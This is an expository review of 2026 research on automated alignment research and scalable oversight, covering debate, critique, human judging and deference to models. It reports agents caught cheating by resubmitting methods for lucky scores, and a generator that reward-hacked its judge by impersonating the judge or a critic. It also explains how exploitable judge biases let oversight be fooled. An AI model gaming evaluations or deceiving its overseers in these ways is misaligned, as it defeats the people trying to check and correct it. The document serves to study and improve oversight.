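By 2026, agents were good enough for researchers to compare them directly with experts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to make small models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and tried again.

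The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. On a benchmark where a perfect score is 1, it is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method has to do well on all of them to score highly. For example, closing 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another gives a score of only 10%. The researchers disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

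For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each method. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven problems, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the problems, every human method was disqualified or failed to score above zero.

This doesn't show that a typical idea from an agent is better than one from a person. The researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of beating the best human idea, at least one of the 150 would succeed 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can search on a scale that people cannot match. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting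 training compute, and the researchers were paid $150.

A second experiment varied only the person's involvement in the pipeline. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, which they had to implement faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

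This seems to contradict Co-Scientist's result, in which ideas from experts ended up ahead. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues' agents could find out within an hour or so that a starting idea was poor and replace it, so the starting point mattered less. In biomedicine, where a test takes much longer, a good starting idea could matter more. The 2026 agents were also much stronger, and both groups of runs drew on a survey of published research, so even the agents without a human idea built on human work. Since Co-Scientist rated its own hypotheses, the advantage of the experts' ideas may not have been real.

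People and agents can also take turns improving a system. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a system for ranking search results in which a human design improved the results by 0.118%. An agent working with a scientist then added another 0.083%, about two-fifths of the total gain. This shows that the agent could improve on a person's design, but not how much it could have achieved without that design.

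### Choosing experiments

A researcher with limited computing power has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. A person or a model described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always ran it and reported the results. The human participants therefore worked alongside an agent, choosing the experiments and interpreting the results while the agent did the coding.

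Each of the eight machine-learning tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They measured how much computing a model needed to match a score. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2.

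The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. But the test was demanding because it compared the model's average run with the best of at least two experts. A run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a person, mostly because of salaries.

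The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied when they reran the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. A person reviewing its work could ask it to repeat one before it built on a lucky result.

Experts did not have a clear advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either. Most of the human submissions combined known methods, and only 8% changed a known method substantially. Week-long tasks may be too short for anyone to invent something new, so this is weak evidence about longer projects.

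### Judging proposals without a test

Agents have done worse when they had to judge untested ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

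With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The best model may therefore have been barely better than chance, and the lower scores in the rerun don't necessarily mean that newer models are worse. They do suggest that progress in other areas has not carried over to this one.

As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, the test compares models' judgments with experts' preferences, not with how the research turned out. A model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes be right. People might also agree with one another because they share the same training and follow the same fashions. The 77% shows that people predict expert opinion better than models do, but not that they are better at predicting which research will be good.

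These results are consistent with the agents' success at proposing methods and choosing experiments. In those studies, the agents could try an idea, look at the score and keep whatever worked, so they did not need to know in advance which idea was best. Without such a test, somebody has to judge which idea to pursue, and errors in judgement accumulate.

Suppose one of 128 proposals is much better than the rest, and a judge looks for it in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win seven comparisons in a row. If the judge picks it 60% of the time in each comparison, it wins the tournament with probability 0.6⁷, or about 3%. If the judge picks it 77% of the time, the probability is about 16%. Both are better than the 0.8% chance of picking it at random, but far below what a reliable test would achieve. Real comparisons between a very good proposal and a poor one might be easier, and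 an Elo tournament gives a proposal more than one chance. But extra comparisons help much less if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested this explanation by hiding the scoring method from the models on four tasks, so the models had to judge their own progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. Such drops would be expected if the agents depend on a clear score, but neither was statistically significant. Also, no experts attempted the harder version. If they too had needed twice as much computing, the models' performance relative to them would not have changed.

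Even when there is a score, somebody has to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues found that methods optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise well, so the result depended on people having chosen several. A monitor also caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became the reported method for any problem. The person who designs the test and its safeguards affects every method the agents find, even without proposing any.

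Making a person the judge may not be enough when the work is hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that both people and agents miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A person who judges research proposals correctly 77% of the time does better than the models in *TASTE*, but would still get nearly one in four wrong.

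## How to spend limited human time

When models do most of the work in a pipeline, someone has to decide which items a person should examine and whether that person should write, criticise or judge.

### A simple throughput model

This model is an illustration, with invented numbers except where it names a source. Suppose people have H minutes available, spend t minutes on each item they examine, and examine a share p of all items. The pipeline can then handle

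N = H / (pt)

items. At the roughly 50 minutes that McAleese and colleagues' contractors took per critique, one person working an eight-hour day can cover about 10 items if all of them are escalated. If models escalate only 5%, the same day covers 480 / (0.05 × 50) = 192 items. The person still examines about 10, and the other 182 go out on the models' word alone.

This has a cost in quality. The pipeline catches a fault only if the filter escalates the item and the person then finds the fault, so

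share of faults caught = f × h,

where f is the filter's catch rate and h is the person's catch rate on the items the filter escalates. If f is 70% and h is 80%, the pipeline catches 56% of the faults. The table applies these rates to a stream in which 2% of items are faulty, and adds a person who picks 5% of items at random.

| One working day | Person examines everything | Person examines a random 5% | Person examines the filter's 5% |
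|---|---|---|---|
| Items handled | 9.6 | 192 | 192 |
| Faulty items among them | 0.19 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Faults caught | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| Share of faults caught | 80% | 4% | 56% |
| Faults that get through | 0.04 | 3.69 | 1.69 |

With the filter, the person catches 14 times as many faults in the same day. More faults also get through than if the person examined everything, because the pipeline releases 20 times as many items. The filter is a clear improvement if the other 182 items would otherwise go out unchecked. If they would instead wait until somebody had time for them, examining everything is slower but safer.

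The filter in this example has to be quite good. To catch 70% of the faults while escalating only 5% of items, it must raise false alarms on fewer than 4% of the sound ones. The model also treats t and h as fixed, but escalated items are probably harder than average. If each took 100 minutes, the day would cover 96 items instead of 192. People also get tired, which Zhang and colleagues represent as a limit on the number of rounds of questions a person can carry out.

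### Minutes per item

The value of t varies greatly between designs. Two further experiments give times for judging and debating. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people took about 11 minutes to judge either a three-round debate or a consultancy, so hearing a second side did not noticeably lengthen the job. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of persuasion, people spent an average of 15 minutes debating a model, which is only a rough guide to how long someone would need to argue a side carefully for a judge.

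| What the person does | Experiment | Human minutes per item | Items in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants a bug | McAleese and colleagues | Not reported | |
| Writes a question that fools a model, with the most efficient assistant | Bartolo and colleagues | 11 per success | 43 |
| Revises a conference review after feedback | Thakkar and colleagues | Not reported | |
| Writes a critique of code unaided | McAleese and colleagues | 50 | 10 |
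| Edits a model's critique of code | McAleese and colleagues | Not reported | |
| Reviews a small program, starting from GPT-4's draft | Tufano and colleagues | 56 | 9 |
| Criticises a larger model's critiques in mathematics | Wen and colleagues | 21 | 23 |
| Debates a model | *Tailored Truths* | 15 | 32 |
| Debates another person before a human judge | Michael and colleagues | About 120, for all three people | 4 |
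| Judges a debate | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 11 | 44 |
| Checks a solution to a school mathematics problem | Zhou and colleagues | About 1 | About 480 |
| Sets a research goal and reviews the final proposals | Gottweis and colleagues | Up to about 240 | 2 |
| Checks research agents after each stage | Schmidgall and colleagues | Not reported | |

These items are too different to rank the designs from the table. A research goal that leads to a useful drug is worth more than 200 checked arithmetic problems. But within debate, judging takes far less human time than having people argue both sides. Editing a model's critique improved precision, but without a time for that design, nobody can say how much human time the improvement took.

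People can learn the background material once and use it for several items. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, two or three participants usually read a story and then debated several questions about it with different judges. If reading takes 30 minutes and a debater argues three questions, the reading adds 10 minutes to each debate instead of 30. A reviewer who stays with one codebase, or an expert who handles every question about one set of records, would save time in the same way.

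### Choosing what to escalate

The best evidence that a model can choose which items a person should review is McAleese and colleagues' test on "flawless" ChatGPT answers. Reviewers confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, compared with 6% in a second rating without critiques. At these rates, a reviewer has to examine about four flagged answers to confirm one problem, or about 17 answers chosen without the critic.

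The time saved also depends on what share of the answers CriticGPT flagged, which the researchers do not report. Suppose there are 1,000 answers. If CriticGPT flags 250, reviewers will confirm 60 problems, as many as a second rating of all 1,000 would find, in a quarter of the reviews. If it flags only 50, reviewers will spend less time but confirm just 12 problems, and most will remain.

The answers that CriticGPT passed did not get an equally careful review, so its catch rate, f, is also unknown. Measuring f in a working pipeline is slow when faults are rare. In the earlier example, about 0.6% of the items that the filter passes are faulty, so a person who checked one of them at random each day would find a fault about once in 200 working days. Planting faults would be quicker. If the filter escalated 35 of 50 planted faults, its catch rate on such faults would be 70%, give or take about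 13 percentage points, though its catch rate on natural faults could differ.

A pipeline can also rank items instead of just flagging them. McAleese and colleagues scored critiques with their reward model and found that answers with high-scoring critiques were more likely to contain a real problem, and that those critiques contained fewer invented problems. Someone with time to review ten answers could therefore choose the ten whose critiques scored highest. The researchers do not say how much ranking improved on the 24%.

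### When a challenger helps

People who write critiques for a judge need to know whether the critiques improve the judge's decisions. Elasky and colleagues studied this with models in every role. One model both proposed solutions and critiqued them, and a weaker model judged whether the solutions were correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so the critic had no hidden information to reveal.

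The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. An F1 score combines precision and recall. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most of the solutions are correct. The table shows how much debate improved this score over consultancy. The last column shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself after reading a critic.

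| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 25–53% |

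The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. The three pairs that improved did so mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic is useful only if it classifies solutions as right or wrong more accurately than the judge does alone, and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. Neither condition held in the two pairs that did not improve. All five pairs had a model that was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough. The rule is tentative because there were so few pairs. The three that improved also contained the most capable models, so general ability could explain part of the pattern.

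Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairs that improved, judges who also read rebuttals reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit did not come from extra text.

The results suggest how to use a human challenger, although no person took part. Before giving someone the job, an organisation could have that person and the model judge classify the same answers, for which the correct classifications are known, and compare their accuracy. The contractors who caught fewer planted bugs than GPT-4 might well fail this test on short pieces of code, while an engineer who has maintained a private codebase for years might pass it on that codebase.

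A person who passes should probably write one critique and move on to another item. If a critique takes 50 minutes and answering the reply takes another 25, leaving replies unanswered raises the day's total from about six items to almost ten. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a model judge may add little to what a good human challenger already knows. The pipeline would then be about as accurate as that person, who could give the verdict instead.

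In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, which is a reason for caution about stopping that early. Those judges depended on the debaters for evidence, and one debater was always defending a wrong answer. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the critic chose its own position and the judge could check everything. One message may be enough from an honest challenger whose evidence the judge can check, but not from one who might be misleading the judge. It is also unknown whether a model would check a person's critique as carefully as another model's, or defer to it.

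### Keeping the person as judge

The alternative is to let models argue and have the person decide. Carro and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. Each participant chose between two statements, one true and one false, then read a debate or held a consultancy session and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, in three rounds of up to 100 words per side.

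Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who tried consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate result is less impressive as a measure of how well people judge. Chance is 50%, and with 92 people, a score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The group's initial accuracy was also unusually low, which left more room to improve. In two of the other experiments, participants read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller but more reliable, and about four in ten verdicts were still wrong.

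Debate did not consistently make model judges more accurate, but they were right far more often than people. The table shows results for models that the researchers had not told to hold a particular belief beforehand.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main debate experiment | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
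| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts already, so a debate could add little. For questions like these, replacing a model judge with a person would use human time and lower accuracy. The case for a human judge is stronger when models are likely to share a false belief. When the researchers instructed models to start from a false belief, most rarely recovered. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while people who started with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20% to 44%. However, the models' false beliefs were artificial, and the models may partly have been following the instruction.

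People also need to understand what the debaters are arguing about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes mostly negative results from a 2024 experiment by Rein, in which people with no coding experience judged models' debates about code.

Using several judges costs more time and helps only a little at this level of accuracy. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate separately. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when the researchers gave confident people more weight. This is about what one would expect. If three judges are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

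a²(3 − 2a).

If three judges decide independently and the majority answer is taken, judges who are each right 58.6% of the time reach 62.8% accuracy, and judges who are each right 90% of the time reach 97.2%. Adding judges therefore helps much more when each one is already good. At 11 minutes per judgement, three judgements take 33 minutes, which is less than one 50-minute critique. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate.

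A pipeline could instead accept confident verdicts and escalate the rest. The researchers tested this on a pool of judgements, 61.3% of which were right. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time but made up only 27.6% of the pool. Someone else would therefore have to examine almost three-quarters of the items, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

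### How few judgements a debate needs

In theory, a judge can decide a very large question by looking at a tiny part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read from the input and the transcript to be sure of deciding correctly.

Suppose the question is the output of a circuit made of simple logic gates. As in doubly-efficient debate, one debater, Alice, writes out every step, here the value of each gate, and her opponent, Bob, names one that is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's message and the values Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge has to read at most

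log₂(s) + 3

bits. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion, since doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for essentially every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits a judge must read grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. They give about 20 bits as the requirement for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. But their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit needed to check the debate, so it can be two or three times as high. No protocol can do much better than 20 bits, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each one in light of the previous answers, can reach only about 2ᵏ different positions. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must therefore read at least 20.

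These counts are in bits, which can take very different amounts of time to check. A person can check a logic gate in a moment, but a step in a real argument might require deciding whether a study has a serious flaw, which could take much longer. The proof also assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake. If a person judges the disputed step wrongly, the whole verdict can be wrong, so some of the time saved should probably be used to have several people check that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real models would need so few checks.

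The saving also applies only to the judge. A person in Alice's place would have to write down a million values, and a person in Bob's place would have to find the wrong one. At one second per value, going through all of them would take about 35 eight-hour days.

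## What the evaluations can and cannot show

Researchers measure the value of human criticism and judging by three outcomes. Some count how many of the faults listed in a critique are real and how many are invented. Others measure how accurate a judge is after reading the critique. A few train a model on the judge's verdicts and test how the model behaves. An organisation that wants to catch errors in finished work needs accurate verdicts, while one that wants a more reliable model also needs the training to succeed.

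### From a better critique to a better model

A critic can identify the right verdict and still fail to convince the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on mathematics problems with known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge, a weaker model, of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

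More accurate verdicts don't guarantee a better model either, because training depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. An equal gain in accuracy that came from approving more correct solutions might improve training less.

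It also matters whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose two judges each approve 5% of faulty programs. A model has little to learn from the first judge's mistakes if they are random, but if the second judge always approves programs with a reassuring comment at the top, the model can learn to write the comment. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make training worse. The ideal test would train one model on ratings from contractors who had critiques and another on ratings from contractors who did not, then compare the models' code. This was too expensive, so the researchers assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

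Kenton and colleagues did test this last link, with models in every role. A generator solved mathematics problems, and a critic argued that each solution was wrong. A weaker judge, which did not change during training, gave the generator a reward r between 0 and 1 and the critic a reward of 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge's errors (*reward hacking*), and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic trained alongside it, the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

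Training sometimes succeeded even when the critiques were not good. In one variant, the researchers weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it. The critic invented errors, the judge believed them, and the verdicts got worse. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Someone who had only rated the critiques would have expected the training to fail.

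These results may not apply to human critics. In preliminary experiments, critics that did not train alongside the generator worked no better than having no critic. People cannot read every answer the generator writes in training, so a critic model trained on their critiques would have to replace them. That model might fall behind the generator unless people kept writing new critiques.

### Switching one role

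An experiment would isolate what a person contributes by switching one role between a person and a model while keeping the items, the judge and the time budget the same. For example, a person and a model could each critique 900 functions like the file-opening one, half of them faulty. Judges from the same pool would each read one of the two critiques without knowing who wrote it. Other judges would see the functions with no critique, to show whether either challenger helped. The researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set of verdicts to measure the third outcome.

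Time budgets are hard to match between people and models because a model can write a critique in seconds that takes a person 50 minutes. If both get 50 minutes, the experiment tests whether the person can do something the model can't. Giving both the same amount of money instead tests whether the person is worth paying, since the model can write many critiques and submit the best.

The table shows the closest existing experiments.

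| Role switched | Experiment | Outcome measured | Main difference from the ideal design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | McAleese and colleagues | Quality of the critique | No measure of whether judges decided better |
| Both debaters | Michael and colleagues | Judge accuracy | Two roles switched at once, with conditions added in different months |
| Last critic in a chain | Wen and colleagues | Accuracy of the critic's own answer | Only 64 questions per test |
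| Judge | Carro and colleagues | Judge accuracy | Each person judged one debate, and each model about 200 |
| Source of a research idea | Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Behaviour of a trained model | The person supplied an idea for training, not a critique |

Carro and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of people and models, because they had both judge debates from the same set. But they varied the judge, so their results do not show what a person adds as a generator or challenger. None of these experiments replaced just one of two debaters, and none trained a model on verdicts informed by human critiques.

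### How many debates are enough

Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when models debate, and putting people in the debaters' places would raise this to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

debates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At two person-hours per debate, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the human condition would take 1,800 person-hours. The model condition would be much cheaper, because only the judge's time counts. At 11 minutes per judgement, it would take 165 hours.

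Larger differences are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% would take only about 200 debates per condition. Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points.

Using the same questions in both conditions can reduce the number needed. If one condition gives the right verdict and the other the wrong one on only 15% of questions, about 470 questions are enough. Using the same judges repeatedly can increase the number, because a good judge tends to be right every time. If each judge decides 20 debates in one condition, and the correlation between a judge's results is 0.05, the experiment needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many debates. Having every judge work in both conditions avoids most of this increase, but what people learn in one debate can then affect how they judge the next.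 Participants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* judged an average of 8.8 debates each, while Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each person only one.

Small experiments also make it hard to show that two conditions are equally good. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who answered about the debated claim itself. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so most of the benefit could have disappeared.

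### When people defer to the model

A person who works with a model can score well without overseeing it. Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which asks questions about a story, and the five-minute limit left too little time to read it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

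| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person questioning the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did much better than people or the model alone. Participants said it helped to ask for specific facts first, or to ask about each option separately and look for contradictions. Bowman and colleagues saw this as an encouraging start but did not think the method would be good enough to oversee more capable systems.

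In *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI, 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging pattern. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. The researchers suggest that people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise.

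A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, a score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer to the rest, and the model is right 57.2% of the time, their combined score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues found. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. But it shows that people could have reached this score without catching a single error through questioning.

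The number of messages is weaker evidence, because people probably ask more about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where people could seldom know the answer in advance. Participants often checked what the model said by asking it for a quotation and searching the story for it.

As models improve, this strategy gives higher scores but less oversight. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same people would score about 97%, but they would still catch errors only on questions they could have answered alone. If the questions were too hard for any person, they would catch no errors.

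### Two experiments in which questioning did not help

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two options, and most people could not answer it unaided. In the first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options.

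Participants who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model's own 75%. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers.

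In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the person needed to provide little oversight. In 40, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information from the replies, or both. Participants who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong. This suggests that reading a case for the other side can make people defer less to the model, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

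The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes on research. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Altogether, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research and scored no higher than if they had accepted every answer.

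After doing the research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. This is *confirmation bias*, a tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The research questions may not have helped because many pointed in unhelpful directions. When GPT-4's answers were wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

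These experiments tested simple methods with non-experts, and Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about better methods such as longer debates. The results do show that every experiment should compare its participants with someone who always accepts the model's answer. It should also report accuracy separately for the cases where the model is wrong. A person who always defers would score 75% overall in these experiments but 0% when the model is wrong.

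### A score that deference cannot raise

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery make a similar criticism of judge accuracy in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025). They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models usually choose correctly, the judge would be very accurate despite providing no oversight.

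Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much a model gains by telling the truth. The researchers run the protocol twice on each question. The model argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other, and each time the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is right. The score is

log(p_true) − log(p_false).

If the judge gives a truthful model a probability of 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge gives both a probability of 1. Unlike judge accuracy, this score does not depend on how often the model chooses to lie. Evaluators can therefore compare debate and consultancy more fairly, without deciding whether the consultant picks its own side.

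Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the benchmark on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing. They used a variant of the score that runs from −2 to 2 and avoids infinite values. Debate scored about 1.4, compared with 1.24 when the judge decided alone and 1.23 when it read one argument. Consultancy scored 0.3 to 0.4, which suggests that letting this judge question a single consultant made it easier to mislead.

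The score is closer to the third outcome than judge accuracy is, because it measures what training would reward. But the researchers did not train any models, and a model told to lie may behave differently from one that has learned to lie. The score is also an average, so it could hide a rare but disastrous failure. No people took part, although researchers could use the same method to compare a human challenger with a model.

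### Who the people were

The people in these experiments include paid programmers, student debaters, online workers and a few domain experts, so "a person" means something different from one experiment to the next. Sometimes researchers deliberately leave out the most capable people. Bowman and colleagues dropped two of their ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. This was reasonable for studying oversight by non-experts, but the results don't show what the best available person would contribute.

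The relative ability of the person and the model may even determine whether working together helps. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. The combination of people and an AI system usually beat either alone when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. A result obtained when people were ahead could therefore reverse once a new model overtakes them.

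The value that people add to a model can shrink before an experiment to measure it is finished. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates in about seven months, and at that pace, 900 debates would take more than three years. A larger team could work faster, but in code review, the value that people added to the leading model fell by about half in five months.

Researchers can reuse the human half of a comparison with later models if they keep the material. Michael and colleagues released their debates, so others could have a current model argue the same questions and pay only for new judging. The old debates would also need to be rejudged, because people in 2026 may trust a model's arguments more or less than people did in 2023. A model judge would need new questions, because the stories are in the public domain and probably in the training data of many models, so the judge could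 recognise the answer. This doesn't matter for debaters, which are allowed to read the stories.
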